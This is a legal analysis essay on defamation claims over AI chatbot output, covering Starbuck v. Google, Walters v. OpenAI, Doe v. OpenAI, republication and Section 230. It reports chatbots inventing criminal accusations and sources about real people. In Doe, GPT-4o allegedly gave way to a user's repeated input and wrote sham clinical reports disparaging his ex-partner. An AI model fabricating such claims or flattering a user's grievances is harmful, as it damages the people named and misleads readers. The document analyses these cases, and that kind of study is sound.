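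According to the complaint, Starbuck discovered in December 2023 that Google's first chatbot, Bard, was linking him to a notorious white supremacist. Bard would also argue for his execution when asked. He complained in a post on X that tagged Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee, Carla Sonnenberg, contacted him the same day. In February 2024, the month Google merged Bard into Gemini, she wrote that she had tried to help him without success and had resigned.

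The 22 statements Starbuck is suing Google over date from 14 August to 17 October 2025. Many accuse him of sexual assault or harassment, and some of these involve a minor. Four place him in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Others claim he has a criminal record and refer to an ex-wife who does not exist. The last says he shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Starbuck also says Google's AI invented sources for its claims. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true.

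Google's lawyers disputed the element of publication, arguing that Starbuck had not alleged who received the statements or in what circumstances. But he had alleged that his children and colleagues received them, and he described two people who approached him in 2025 after Google's AI gave them false information, one about assault allegations and the other about the riot. The judge gave the most weight to Starbuck's allegation that he received a response from the chatbot stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users.

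Google pointed out that Starbuck was calling its AI a habitual liar while asking the court to believe it on this point. Google also asked Adams to infer that manipulative inputs had produced the chatbot's supposed admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams rejected both arguments. She wrote that it was at least possible that the AI tracks what it tells users, had counted correctly and had answered without improper manipulation by Starbuck. It was also possible that the AI could examine its own design and had reported accurately on it. She called that theory sensational but left it for discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

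Both possibilities seem remote, because the process by which a language model produces text doesn't count what other users have read or reveal what its engineers intended. Someone who asks a chatbot how many people it has misled, or whether its makers are biased, has already put most of the admission into the question. If Starbuck's questions in the chat logs were worded this way, the number and the confession will be very weak evidence.

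Starbuck's prompts would matter less to the rest of the case. They might show that he drew out some of the 22 statements himself, and a statement that reached only him would not count as published. But they could not explain what Google's AI told the two strangers. His lawyer admitted at the hearing that identifying those strangers, who would then have to testify, was likely to be a problem.

Google relied heavily on *Walters*, reading it as a test of whether a reasonable reader would have taken the statement as fact and whether the actual recipient believed it. Adams gave two reasons why *Walters* did not help Google. First, a plaintiff in Delaware need not prove that a recipient believed the statement, only that a third party would understand it as defamatory. Second, what a reasonable reader would have thought depends on the circumstances in which people received the answers. Cason had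 studied those circumstances after discovery, but Adams had no evidence of them.

The claims about fault differed too. Walters had argued that OpenAI sold a research tool it knew could hallucinate, while Starbuck alleges that Google designed its AI to defame him and ignored his warnings. Neither Starbuck nor Google argued that Georgia law applied, and a Georgia trial judge's decision would not have bound a Delaware court anyway.

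*Starbuck* leaves open whether a chatbot's answer counts as the company's own statement. Google accepted, only for this motion, that an AI output "can be defamatory", and Adams wrote that she took no position on whether such claims are viable. Her opinion also does not address Section 230, because Google's motion rested on publication, actual malice and damages.

On damages, Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, does not presume harm from a defamatory statement, as Delaware's does for some accusations. Adams found that she did not have to choose between the two states' laws, because Starbuck had described fearing an attack on his family and Tennessee allows recovery for emotional distress.

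### Can a general warning defeat a claim?

If a warning under the text box is enough to stop readers believing an answer, AI companies will almost never be liable for defamation, and Goldman remarks that this kind of litigation is then moot. OpenAI's lawyers cited decisions in which cautious wording had protected a defendant. Walters replied that those defendants had been cautious about the specific claim they were making. One, for example, had predicted that a bad audit "should prove" fraud at a company. Walters compared ChatGPT to a neighbourhood gossip who admits not knowing whether a story is true and then tells it anyway. He also cited a Georgia decision holding that calling a book a novel does not protect its author if readers could reasonably take a passage as fact about a real person.

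The comparison with the gossip is a good one because ChatGPT's standing notice didn't help Riehl tell a true answer from a false one. The notice, "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", was on the screen both when ChatGPT gave him an accurate summary and when it invented a lawsuit. It did give him a reason to check, which he did. But people use chatbots to avoid looking things up themselves. OpenAI's own expert described ChatGPT as a research tool, according to Walters, and nobody would use a research tool if they disbelieved all its answers.

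A commentator for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, welcomes the *Walters* ruling because it gives companies a reason to be open about their products' faults. OpenAI's terms tell users not to rely on its answers as "a sole source of truth". If courts treated every such warning as an admission of guilt, lawyers would tell companies to delete them, and users would be worse off. But a warning costs almost nothing, so a company that could avoid liability with one would have less reason to spend money on making the model accurate.

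The specific warnings in *Walters* were more convincing than the general one. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link and that it lacked information about the period in which the foundation filed its suit. A reader who gets a summary of a document right after such a message has good reason to doubt it. But those messages reflected the limits of a 2023 product without internet access. Many chatbots now search the web and, as NewsGuard's audits showed, rarely decline to answer questions about the news. The homeowner might have seen only a confidently worded paragraph and the usual disclaimer in small print.

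In *Starbuck*, Google argued that its disclaimers would have stopped any reasonable person from relying on the answers and that they ruled out actual malice. Adams would not consider the disclaimers yet because Starbuck's complaint did not mention them and Google had not put them in evidence. She could not tell what they said, how prominent they were or whether the people reading about Starbuck had seen them. She added that Google had cited no decision on how a disclaimer affects a claim of intentional falsehood. A notice that the product sometimes makes mistakes would be a poor defence if Starbuck could prove that Google meant to defame him.

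A warning shown to the user may never reach the people who see the answer later. Cason's ruling was about a reader in Riehl's position, which the builder's neighbours were not in, because they saw a cropped picture. What they believed matters mainly to the claim against whoever posted the picture.

### What changes when the target complains

Once a complaint arrives, someone at the company knows that a named person denies a specific accusation. The denial alone proves nothing, since people also deny true accusations. But it is usually easy to check whether someone has a criminal conviction, and a company that neither checks nor acts is in a weaker position to say it had no reason for doubt.

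The timing of a complaint matters because actual malice depends on "what the writer knew when he wrote it", in the words of a Georgia decision that OpenAI cited in its defence. A newspaper prints a story once, so a complaint usually comes too late to affect what the editor knew, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user. If courts regard each answer as a new statement by the company, then the company knows more when it makes a statement after a complaint than it did before.

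Walters had sent no complaint, so he could not use this route. He argued that asking for a retraction would have been useless, because Riehl already knew the accusation was false by the time Walters heard of it, and a company cannot retract what a chatbot wrote in a finished conversation. That may be true of the answer Riehl had read, but a letter could still have influenced what OpenAI did about later answers. Walters also said that even after he sued, an OpenAI witness would not say whether the company had taken any measures to stop ChatGPT from repeating the accusation.

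Starbuck did complain to Google, whose legal department received his letters of 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first five statements in his suit appeared two days later, on 14 August. Adams described one way this could amount to actual malice. The letters would need to have identified the same false statements and reached the people responsible for policing the AI's output. Those people would then need to have done nothing, though they could act, while the AI kept giving the statements to other users.

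Starbuck has not proved any of this. Neither side had shown Adams the letters, so she did not know whether they listed particular statements or only complained in general terms. Google argued that its legal department was not the same as the engineers responsible for the AI. The Supreme Court requires a plaintiff to show that the individuals responsible for a publication had the guilty state of mind, so telling just any part of the company isn't enough. Adams found hardly any case law on how to apply this to AI. She would not assume that the lawyers had no responsibility for the output, because running such a system "is certainly a team effort".

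Starbuck may find it hardest to show that his letters covered the statements that followed. By his account, Google's AI kept producing new accusations rather than just repeating a rumour, and the five on 14 August ranged from child neglect to pretending to have served in the military. Suppose his letters complained about an invented assault and the chatbot then made up a shooting. Starbuck could argue that Google knew its AI was unreliable about him in particular, and so knew that the next accusation was probably false too. Google could reply that this is only a narrower version of the general knowledge that Cason found insufficient. Starbuck's argument seems stronger if there were many false statements and no true ones, because at some point the company has good reason to doubt any damaging claim its model produces about him.

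Google's responsibility also depends on what it could have done to prevent the false statements. Blocking one false sentence would not stop a model from inventing another. Making the chatbot decline any question about a named person's crimes would be more effective, but it would also suppress true information, and politicians with criminal convictions would soon ask for it. Adams did not require Starbuck to propose a remedy at this stage, but if the case goes to trial, the jury would probably want to hear one.

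A plaintiff can also prove actual malice from circumstances. Adams listed facts that courts have accepted as evidence, including that the defendant fabricated a story, had a motive to harm the target or refused to retract. She therefore gave some weight to the sources that Google's AI allegedly invented and to Starbuck's posts on X, even though the posts concerned the older chatbot. An invented source is evidence of malice in a reporter, who knows that he made it up. The inference is much weaker here because models invent sources without anyone at the company intending it.

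As a private person, the builder would have to prove only that the company was careless, not that it acted with actual malice, and a letter the company had ignored would be much better evidence than Walters had. He should send one to the chatbot's developer, and to the deployer if that is a different company, with the false answer and proof that no investigation took place.

### Pending suits over AI summaries

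The Minnesota solar contractor Wolf River Electric says customers cancelled contracts after reading Google's AI Overview. If that is accurate, the company has the kind of evidence that Walters lacked. Its suit, *LTL LED v. Google*, first stalled over which court should hear it. According to Lambert's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the case had moved from state to federal court, and the company asked in July 2025 to have it sent back. The motion was still pending when Lambert wrote.

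An AI Overview appears above ordinary search results, so a reader may see one after typing only the name of a business. Google would then find it hard to argue that users drew out the false statement. Chatbot disclaimers may also count for less with someone who used a search engine and did not choose to consult a chatbot.

Two suits from June 2026 concern exaggeration. On the Reason website, the law professor Eugene Volokh counts them as the eighth and ninth American claims of defamation by AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, had charged Sergii Grybniak with selling unregistered crypto tokens and with fraud. A court ruled against him on registration but found the facts about the alleged fraud were in dispute. He then settled without admitting anything and paid a $100,000 penalty.

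Grybniak alleges that Google's Gemini described him as legally responsible for material misrepresentations, and that X.AI's Grok cited a federal court ruling that he had committed securities fraud. No court had found that he committed fraud. He says both systems kept producing such statements after he told the companies about the errors.

These cases may be easier for judges to handle than *Walters*. Volokh points out that people often sue newspapers for overstating what a document says, so courts are used to comparing a summary with its source. The defendants can argue that the gist was true, since the regulator did accuse Grybniak of fraud. Grybniak can answer that an investor deciding whether to trust him would see an accusation very differently from a court's finding. Because he notified both companies of the mistake, neither should find it easy to argue that nobody there could have known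 about it.

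## Who answers when the user posts the output?

The builder's simplest defamation claim is against the homeowner. The neighbours read a post by an identifiable person, so the builder doesn't have to persuade a court that software can publish anything, or that a company is responsible for its model's words. The homeowner will probably reply that the chatbot wrote the accusation. That is a weak defence on its own in American law, though it can affect how careless the homeowner looks.

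### Repeating what the chatbot wrote

Under the republication rule, a person who repeats a defamatory statement is liable as if they had made it themselves, even if they name the source. Someone who says "According to my cousin, the builder is a crook" is still accusing the builder. If quoting the cousin were a defence, anyone could avoid liability for ruining a reputation by quoting someone else.

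Lawyers who write about AI generally expect the rule to cover chatbots. Nolo's *Artificial Intelligence, Defamation, and Libel*, a guide for the general public, argues that it shouldn't matter who or what wrote a statement, because the person who publishes it could have reviewed it first. The Texas Lawbook, a legal news site, applies the rule to a developer. On this view, Meta is liable for repeating the false story about Robby Starbuck even if its model picked it up from somebody else.

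The law firm Benesch describes republishers as people who spread a statement they know is false. That is narrower than the general rule, under which a private person like the builder need only show carelessness. Benesch leaves open whether the platform, the user or no one "published" an answer that appeared only because a user typed a particular prompt. The builder can sue over the homeowner's post without settling that question.

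Mentioning the chatbot can still change what a post means. A homeowner who wrote "look at the rubbish this thing invents about our builder" would be repeating the accusation but also saying it was false, and few readers would think worse of the builder. A post headed "ChatGPT says" with no comment is harder to judge, because some neighbours would distrust the source and others would treat it as research. The cropped picture in the builder's case gave readers no reason to doubt the accusation.

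The strangers who copied the picture into other groups also repeated the accusation, although Section 230 may protect people who merely pass on someone else's post.

### How much care the poster had to take

A private person who sues over a statement on a matter of public concern must usually show actual damage, such as lost income, as Eugene Volokh explains in Reason's *The A.I. Defamation Cases Are Here*. The builder has two cancelled contracts, but he must also show that the homeowner was negligent.

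A homeowner who believed the answer without checking it would argue that any reasonable person would have believed something so specific. Many American courts accept a similar argument from newspapers, holding that a paper was not careless if it reprinted a story from a reputable news agency and nothing in the story looked wrong. But news agencies employ reporters and editors to check their stories, while chatbots usually display a notice that their answers may be false.

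That notice could work against the homeowner. In *Walters*, it helped OpenAI because the judge concluded that a reasonable user in the journalist's position would have tried to verify the answer. If reasonable users verify, a user who posts without verifying has been careless. The warning might therefore defeat the builder's claim against the company but help him win against the homeowner, who has less money to pay him.

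A poster who doubted the answer is more likely to be held liable, particularly if the target is a public figure. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court held that reckless disregard for the truth requires serious doubts on the publisher's part, and that failing to investigate is not enough by itself. The Court added that a publisher is unlikely to convince a jury that he acted in good faith if he invented the story or relied entirely on an unverified anonymous telephone call. A chatbot answer with no source looks much like that anonymous call.

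Chat histories make doubt easier to prove than usual. If the homeowner asked "are you sure?" twice before posting, the builder's lawyer would cite the questions as evidence of doubt, while the homeowner would call them an attempt to check. Asking the model again is a poor check because its second answer isn't independent of its first, but the questions might well persuade a jury that the homeowner was trying to get it right. The test also oddly favors a person who never wondered about the accusation over one who wondered and posted anyway.

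The homeowner who supplied the false premise had a further reason for caution that the strangers lacked. Someone who puts a rumour into a question and gets an answer that assumes it is true has no new evidence for it. An honest homeowner might not realise this, so posting the answer is evidence of carelessness but doesn't prove anything worse.

Suppose instead that a rival contractor made up the investigation and asked the chatbot to explain it. The rival didn't know whether the details about March 2022 and the eleven customers were true, but that shouldn't protect him, because he knew the accusation they supported was false. A public figure could prove actual malice against him with little more than the prompt and evidence that he had invented the story.

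### What the crop changes

Courts judge a statement by the meaning readers would reasonably take from it, so a publisher can defame someone by leaving out facts. The Tennessee Supreme Court's decision in *Memphis Publishing Co. v. Nichols* (1978) is a standard example. A newspaper had reported that a woman went to Ruth Nichols's home, found her own husband there with Nichols and shot Nichols. Readers would naturally suspect an affair, but the newspaper had omitted that Nichols's husband and other people were there too. The court held that the literal truth of the sentences was no defence if together they conveyed something false.

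Cutting a recording can have the same effect. In *Price v. Stossel* (2010), a federal appeals court considered a television clip in which the preacher Frederick Price seemed to be boasting about his mansion and yacht. In the full sermon, he was speaking as an imaginary rich man who was unhappy. The court compared the clip with the sermon and agreed with Price that the clip changed the meaning of his words.

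The builder hardly needs this doctrine, because the accusation against him is false with or without the homeowner's question. The crop might still be evidence of fault if the homeowner removed the question to hide it. But people crop screenshots for many reasons, such as to fit a phone screen, and a jury would want more evidence before finding bad faith.

Cropping matters more when the full conversation was harmless. A user might ask for a short story in which a named builder cheats his customers, then post the story without the request. Or the chatbot might mention a rumour and add that it had found no evidence, and the user might cut the second sentence. In both cases the false statement of fact exists only in the edited version. The company could fairly argue that it had defamed nobody, because only the user saw the whole conversation, and the user knew that the story was fiction or that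 the rumour had no support.

### When the company answers for the post as well

Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a person who defames someone is liable for harm caused when others repeat the statement, if he authorised or intended the repetition or could reasonably have expected it. The homeowner posted in a neighbourhood group, where people routinely pass on warnings about local tradesmen, and so would probably be liable for at least some of the copies.

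To apply the rule to the chatbot's maker, the builder would first have to show that the answer was the company's own statement to the homeowner, a question no American court has settled. If he did, the company would have trouble arguing that it never expected users to share answers, since it probably provides a button for sharing them.

OpenAI's argument in *Walters* that ChatGPT is a drafting tool wouldn't help much here, because people usually draft things to send to someone. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, the company also pointed to terms of use that make users "responsible" for their output. Those terms can't bind the builder, who never agreed to them, but a company might use them to recover money from the user afterwards.

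A user's deliberate act can break the causal link between the company and the harm. In general, a careless person isn't responsible for a later person's deliberate wrong unless that wrong was part of the risk that made the first person's conduct careless. The company can easily foresee that an honest homeowner will believe a false answer and repeat it. It can also foresee, less specifically, that some people will use its product to make up accusations. NewsGuard uses malign prompts to test for almost exactly that.

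The company has a better argument in the rival contractor's case. If the rival invented the accusation and was the only person who received the answer, the company didn't make him believe anything false, and it is hard to call the answer a defamatory statement that he then repeated. He would have originated the accusation, and the chatbot would have supplied the wording. If he changed that wording before posting it, he would be even more clearly the author.

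Few real cases are as clear-cut as either example. Some people half believe what they type, and others start with a sincere grievance and end up asking the chatbot to prove it.

### The reports about Jane Doe

A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that her former boyfriend did roughly this. She filed *Doe v. OpenAI* in San Francisco on 9 April 2026. The account that follows comes mainly from the *Complaint* (2026) by her lawyers, Edelson PC, which presents only her side and does not prove her allegations.

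According to Doe, the man was a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur who came to believe, after months of heavy use of OpenAI's GPT-4o, that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. When Doe ended their relationship, he used the chatbot to decide who was at fault. It wrote dozens of reports about her in the style of clinical assessments. In one, it gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. In another, it wrote that she had lied and engaged in "covert psychological abuse". Several included a made-up citation style that alluded to the American Psychological Association.

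Doe says he sent this material to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. One report, which scored her 31.2 out of 120, also went to her managers and his entire family.

Her lawyers write that the reports were "based entirely on his one-sided inputs". They argue that GPT-4o should have rejected his premises or refused to assess a real person. OpenAI could quote the same words to argue that he was the real author. An email that the man sent Doe in July 2025 fits both arguments. He wrote that ChatGPT used to describe him as "metabolically broken" but had come to agree with him after "thousands of hours of consistent, reproducible input". If that is accurate, the model at first disputed his ideas about his health and later accepted them, much as models did under repeated objections in the sycophancy experiments.

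Doe did not have his chat logs when she sued, so her lawyers could not show what he had typed to get any particular report. They inferred what had happened from the reports, his emails and his behaviour.

According to Doe, OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. On 28 August 2025 it closed the man's account for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons" and rejected his appeal. The next day it apologised and restored his access. He then emailed the company's safety team to complain about his subscription and included a link to one of the reports, which gave Doe's full name.

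On 13 November Doe wrote to OpenAI herself. She named the man, called him her stalker, described the reports and the people who had received them, and asked the company to ban him permanently. OpenAI replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that it was reviewing it. She says she heard nothing more. The man's messages became threatening, and in January 2026 police arrested him. Prosecutors charged him with four felonies, including communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial.

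At least one detail may be less alarming than her lawyers suggest. They cite a conversation in his account titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as a sign of violent planning. Volokh guesses from the exhibits, in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), that the title referred to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women deprives fetuses of oxygen.

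### What Doe claims, and the claim she left out

Doe sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, but not the man who sent the reports. She claims negligent entrustment, which traditionally applies to someone who lends a car to a driver he knows to be dangerous. Here it would apply to restoring a dangerous user's account. She also claims that OpenAI was negligent, designed a defective product and failed to warn people of its risks. Under California's unfair competition law, she claims that the chatbot practised psychology without a licence.

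Most of these claims are about a faulty product. Lawyers for other users and their families had already made similar claims, and San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) concerns bringing a group of those earlier suits together. Doe's suit differs because she never used the chatbot. Like the builder, she is the target of output that someone else obtained from it.

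Volokh doubts that most of the plaintiff's claims will succeed. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*, he points out that she describes emotional distress without physical injury, for which product liability and negligence law rarely allow recovery. He also sees a First Amendment problem. American courts have repeatedly refused to hold publishers and broadcasters negligent for speech that led somebody to cause harm. They rejected claims over a video game that allegedly influenced a teenage murderer, and over a stunt on the *Mickey Mouse Club* that partly blinded a child who copied it.

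The courts in those cases reasoned that a negligence standard is vague, so a broadcaster who can't tell what a jury will later consider unreasonable will cut anything risky. Volokh and two co-authors have argued elsewhere that the same protection should extend to AI output, mainly for the sake of users who want to receive it. He finds the objection particularly strong because Doe wants an injunction that would stop ChatGPT from producing diagnostic-style analyses of any identifiable person. He also concedes that the law is new and that he can't predict how courts will treat the claim about unlicensed psychology.

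One reply to the First Amendment argument is that a television programme goes out in the same form to everyone, whereas Doe alleges that GPT-4o wrote reports about one private woman for a man who was stalking her, and that OpenAI had received her warning. Cases about films and songs don't settle what a company should do after such a warning. The reply is weaker for reports written before OpenAI knew anything about her.

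Volokh thinks a libel claim, which Doe hasn't made, might work better. Negligent defamation allows damages for emotional distress without physical injury, and courts accept it despite the First Amendment. The chatbot's reports to the man could count as publication, and OpenAI might also be liable for his forwarding them under the rule on foreseeable repetition.

On Doe's account, OpenAI learned by letter on 13 November that the man was circulating the reports. That would make foreseeability easier to prove than usual, because OpenAI could hardly claim to be surprised that he circulated reports produced after that date. Her lawyers would need the chat logs to establish which reports those were.

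Other parts of a libel claim would be harder. It isn't clear that anyone can prove an integrity score of 26% false, and OpenAI would call most of the language opinion. The statement that she lied on a particular occasion is easier to test. The clinical format might also lead readers to assume that undisclosed evidence supported the scores, and courts are less willing to protect an opinion that implies false facts. OpenAI could add that the man already believed the worst of her and that its chatbot only restated his view. This argument is much weaker for her managers and clients, who saw what looked like an assessment by someone other than him.

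### The order to keep the account closed

The latest reported ruling in *Doe* is a temporary order that does not decide who was at fault. The criminal court had ordered the man's release on 8 April 2026 because the state had taken too long to move him from jail to a mental health facility. Doe sued the next day, and in *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) her lawyers asked for emergency protection and early access to evidence.

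On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers his chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI told the court that it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. Doe's lawyers would say that she had told the company about it in November.

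The logs may matter more than the suspension because they should show whether the man asked for each insult or asked open questions and got the insults unprompted. If he dictated the conclusions, OpenAI has a stronger case that he was the author, although Doe could still argue that the company should have stopped him after her letter.

The man was not a party to the case. OpenAI's lawyers argued that blocking him from all use of ChatGPT would restrict speech too broadly, and cited a Supreme Court decision against banning people from social media. Volokh shares this concern in The Volokh Conspiracy. He accepts that OpenAI may close an account whenever it likes, and that an emergency order might be justified against someone dangerous and seriously unwell. But he objects to a court cutting off someone's access at a hearing where nobody speaks for them.

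### Targets who ask the question themselves

If the builder hears that a chatbot is spreading lies about him, types his own name to check, and reads the accusation alone, he has no claim over that answer, because nobody else received it.

The builder could ask an employee to type the question, so that somebody else reads the answer. An English court accepted a similar tactic in *Duke of Brunswick v. Harmer* (1849). The duke sent a servant to buy a 17-year-old copy of a newspaper, and the court treated the sale as a fresh publication, which allowed him to sue. Modern American courts are less likely to accept this, because consent is a complete defence to defamation, and a person who arranges for a statement to reach his own agent may well have consented to it.

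Under the *Restatement*, the consent defence does not apply to someone who asks in an honest attempt to find out what others are saying about him. Fortune quotes Starbuck's explanation that he saw the dealership's screenshot, couldn't believe it and "checked myself". A single check of that kind looks like an honest inquiry, whereas hundreds of attempts to obtain something worse would look more like collecting grounds for a lawsuit.

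How the target words his question therefore affects his own case. If a builder asks a chatbot to "list this builder's crimes" instead of asking "What do you know about this builder?", his request assumes crimes, and the company's lawyers would say that he invited the answer. Even then, his consent would cover only the answer he asked for. It wouldn't excuse the same false statement if the chatbot had already given it to a customer.

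The builder's own test is also weak evidence of what the customer saw, because the same prompt can produce different answers, as Walters and the journalist found when they repeated the original prompts. He would do better to ask the neighbours for their screenshots.

### Penalties for people who spread AI-made falsehoods

No American court appears to have ordered anyone to pay defamation damages for posting a chatbot's answer. The people those answers were about, such as Starbuck and Doe, have mostly pursued the companies, which have more money.

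Courts and regulators have used other laws to punish people for passing on AI-made falsehoods. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers had filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had assured him that it was. Judge Kevin Castel did not accept this as an excuse and fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He particularly criticised them for standing by the invented cases after the court had questioned them. The case is only a loose guide to the homeowner's position, because neighbours don't share lawyers' professional duty to check what they file.

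Deliberate fakes have led to heavier penalties. In January 2024 the political consultant Steve Kramer used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice in calls discouraging New Hampshire voters from voting in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million for disguising where the calls came from, but a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. In Maryland, the high school athletic director Dazhon Darien received a four-month jail sentence in 2025 on a charge of disrupting the school with a faked recording of his principal making racist remarks.

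Neither penalty was for defamation, and the officials didn't need to decide how much the AI was to blame, because it had done what the men wanted.

### Can a company sue a user for contriving an answer?

A developer might also see itself as a victim if someone spent an hour getting its chatbot to give a vile answer, posted the last line as if it were typical and drove away customers. The closest American analogy is X Corp.'s suit against Media Matters for America, a left-leaning media watchdog, though that case concerned advertising on a social network.

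In November 2023 Media Matters reported that X was showing advertisements for well-known companies beside pro-Nazi posts, and several advertisers withdrew. TheBlaze, a conservative outlet sympathetic to X, reported in *'LFG!' Texas judge sets stage for Elon Musk* that X sued on 20 November. X alleged that Media Matters had used an account that followed only extremists and big advertisers, and had refreshed the page until the ads appeared beside extremist posts. X did not deny that they had appeared together, but complained that readers would wrongly think ordinary users saw the same thing.

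X's allegation resembles an accusation of cropping, since X said the screenshots were real but the method used to produce them was left out. A central claim in the case is business disparagement, although some reports call it a defamation suit. Business disparagement requires a false statement, malice and specific financial losses.

In August 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss the case. In Techdirt's *Elon Musk's Ridiculous SLAPP Suit Gets Green Light from Partisan Judge* (2024), Mike Masnick called the case a SLAPP, a lawsuit meant to silence a critic through the cost of defending it. He argued that letting it continue effectively gave Musk his victory.

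The litigation has been expensive and slow. An appeals court made O'Connor reconsider whether the case belonged in California, and he kept it in Texas, as Koenig (2025) reported in *Media Matters Again Denied Transfer Of X's Nazi Posts Suit*. In December 2025 another appeals court allowed X to pursue related suits in Ireland and Singapore. By then Media Matters had spent millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). In April 2026 the judge in Texas ordered the group to hand over employee lists and information about its editorial process, as Brewer (2026) reported in *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*. The two sides were still exchanging evidence more than two years after X sued.

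The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, also investigated whether Media Matters had "fraudulently manipulated" data on X. A federal court in Washington blocked his demand for records because it chilled the group's speech, according to *Media Matters v. Paxton* by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The ruling limits what a state official may demand but doesn't stop a company from suing.

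An AI company would have its best case against a user who lied about the method, for example by writing "I asked one innocent question and got this" after forty attempts. That is a false statement of fact, and the company's logs would disprove it. A user who posted a real answer without describing the prompt would be much harder to sue, because the chatbot did produce the words. If courts accepted X's argument, leaving out the method would be enough to support a claim.

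Such a rule would seriously threaten people who test chatbots, as NewsGuard does. A researcher who reports an alarming result can't always fit the whole conversation into a headline. Publishing the prompts would be good protection against this kind of suit and would let readers judge the result for themselves. A company with a genuine complaint could publish the full exchange, if its privacy rules allowed, or close the user's account for breaking its terms, and either would cost much less than suing.

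## Do platform-immunity laws protect the developer, the host or the person who shares?

The builder could have a sound defamation claim and still lose because of Section 230, the American statute that bars many claims over content somebody else put online. The site where the homeowner posted the screenshot almost certainly has this protection, and many of the strangers who copied it probably do too. No appeals court has decided whether the law also protects the company whose chatbot wrote the accusation, though most lawyers who have written about the question think it doesn't.

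### What the statute covers

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, a year after a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Under subsection (c)(1), no court may treat the provider or user of an "interactive computer service", such as a website or app, as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". Because publication is an element of defamation, a defendant with this protection wins a defamation case no matter how careless they were.

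The protection does not cover information that the defendant helped to create. *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information, so one sentence can have two providers. If the homeowner and the chatbot company both helped to create the accusation, neither can claim Section 230 protection by attributing it to the other.

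A literal reading of "in part" would leave hardly any website protected, since every site affects how a post looks. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, gave the words a narrower meaning in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com matched people who had spare rooms with people who wanted one. It required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to decide which listings each person saw. Housing groups argued that this was illegal discrimination.

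The court held that a site helps develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com had done so by demanding the answers and sorting people by them. But it kept its immunity for an open comments box, where some users had added discriminatory remarks. In the judges' defamation example, an operator who corrects the spelling in a post keeps immunity, but one who deletes the "not" from "he did not steal the artwork" loses it, because the edit creates the libel.

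A company that loses immunity can still win the case. Roommates.com won four years later, when the same court decided that the housing laws did not apply to choosing a roommate.

### What the user typed and what the model added

Suppose the homeowner pastes in a neighbour's letter accusing the builder of fraud and asks the chatbot to fix the spelling. The company has its best argument for immunity here because the accusation is the neighbour's. Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), suggests that new material from a model falls outside the statute, while a verbatim copy of what the user provided may still be covered.

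An accurate summary of the letter should probably have the same protection. A summary that turned "some customers suspect fraud" into "the builder committed fraud" would be more like deleting the "not". Sergii Grybniak makes roughly this complaint about Gemini and Grok, saying they turned the regulator's accusation of fraud into a finding.

In the builder's case, the chatbot added the attorney general, the date, the eleven customers and the settlement to what the homeowner had typed. The developer could argue that the damaging part came from the user, since news of a fraud investigation hurts a builder with or without a date. The builder would reply that the chatbot turned a question into a statement of fact and added details that made the neighbours believe it. He seems to have the better argument, because the settlement was a new accusation and a contribution "in part" is enough. The developer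 would have a stronger case if the chatbot had only answered that yes, the state had investigated him.

If the homeowner had typed only "Tell me about this builder" and the chatbot had invented the investigation, they would have contributed nothing except the builder's name. The company would have to argue that the information came from the people who wrote its training data. According to an article in the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, companies will probably argue that chatbots "remix" existing information, but this argument should fail when the plaintiff can prove that the falsehood had not appeared anywhere before. Volokh similarly argued in *Large Libel Models?*, his 2023 article on AI and defamation, that a company whose program builds accusations out of text that contains none has materially contributed to what makes them unlawful.

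### The closest ruling so far

The American ruling closest to deciding this question concerns advertising. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors lost money on a Chinese penny stock that scammers had advertised on Facebook and Instagram to inflate its price. The investors alleged that the scammers used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that expands an advertiser's message into new text and images. On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

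Seeborg imagined a scammer who asks the tool for an advertisement promising astronomical weekly returns and gets back a line about people tired of "living paycheck to paycheck". He wrote that the scammer inspired the line but that it was "still the creation of Meta". The scammer resembles the homeowner because he supplies a false claim and the model elaborates on it.

Meta had relied on *Carafano v. Metrosplash.com*, in which a dating site kept its immunity after an impostor used its questionnaire to create a fake profile of an actress. Seeborg distinguished that case because the investors said Meta's tool had generated some of the false statements. On the same day he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, whose plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. Section 230 applied there because someone else had written the advertisements.

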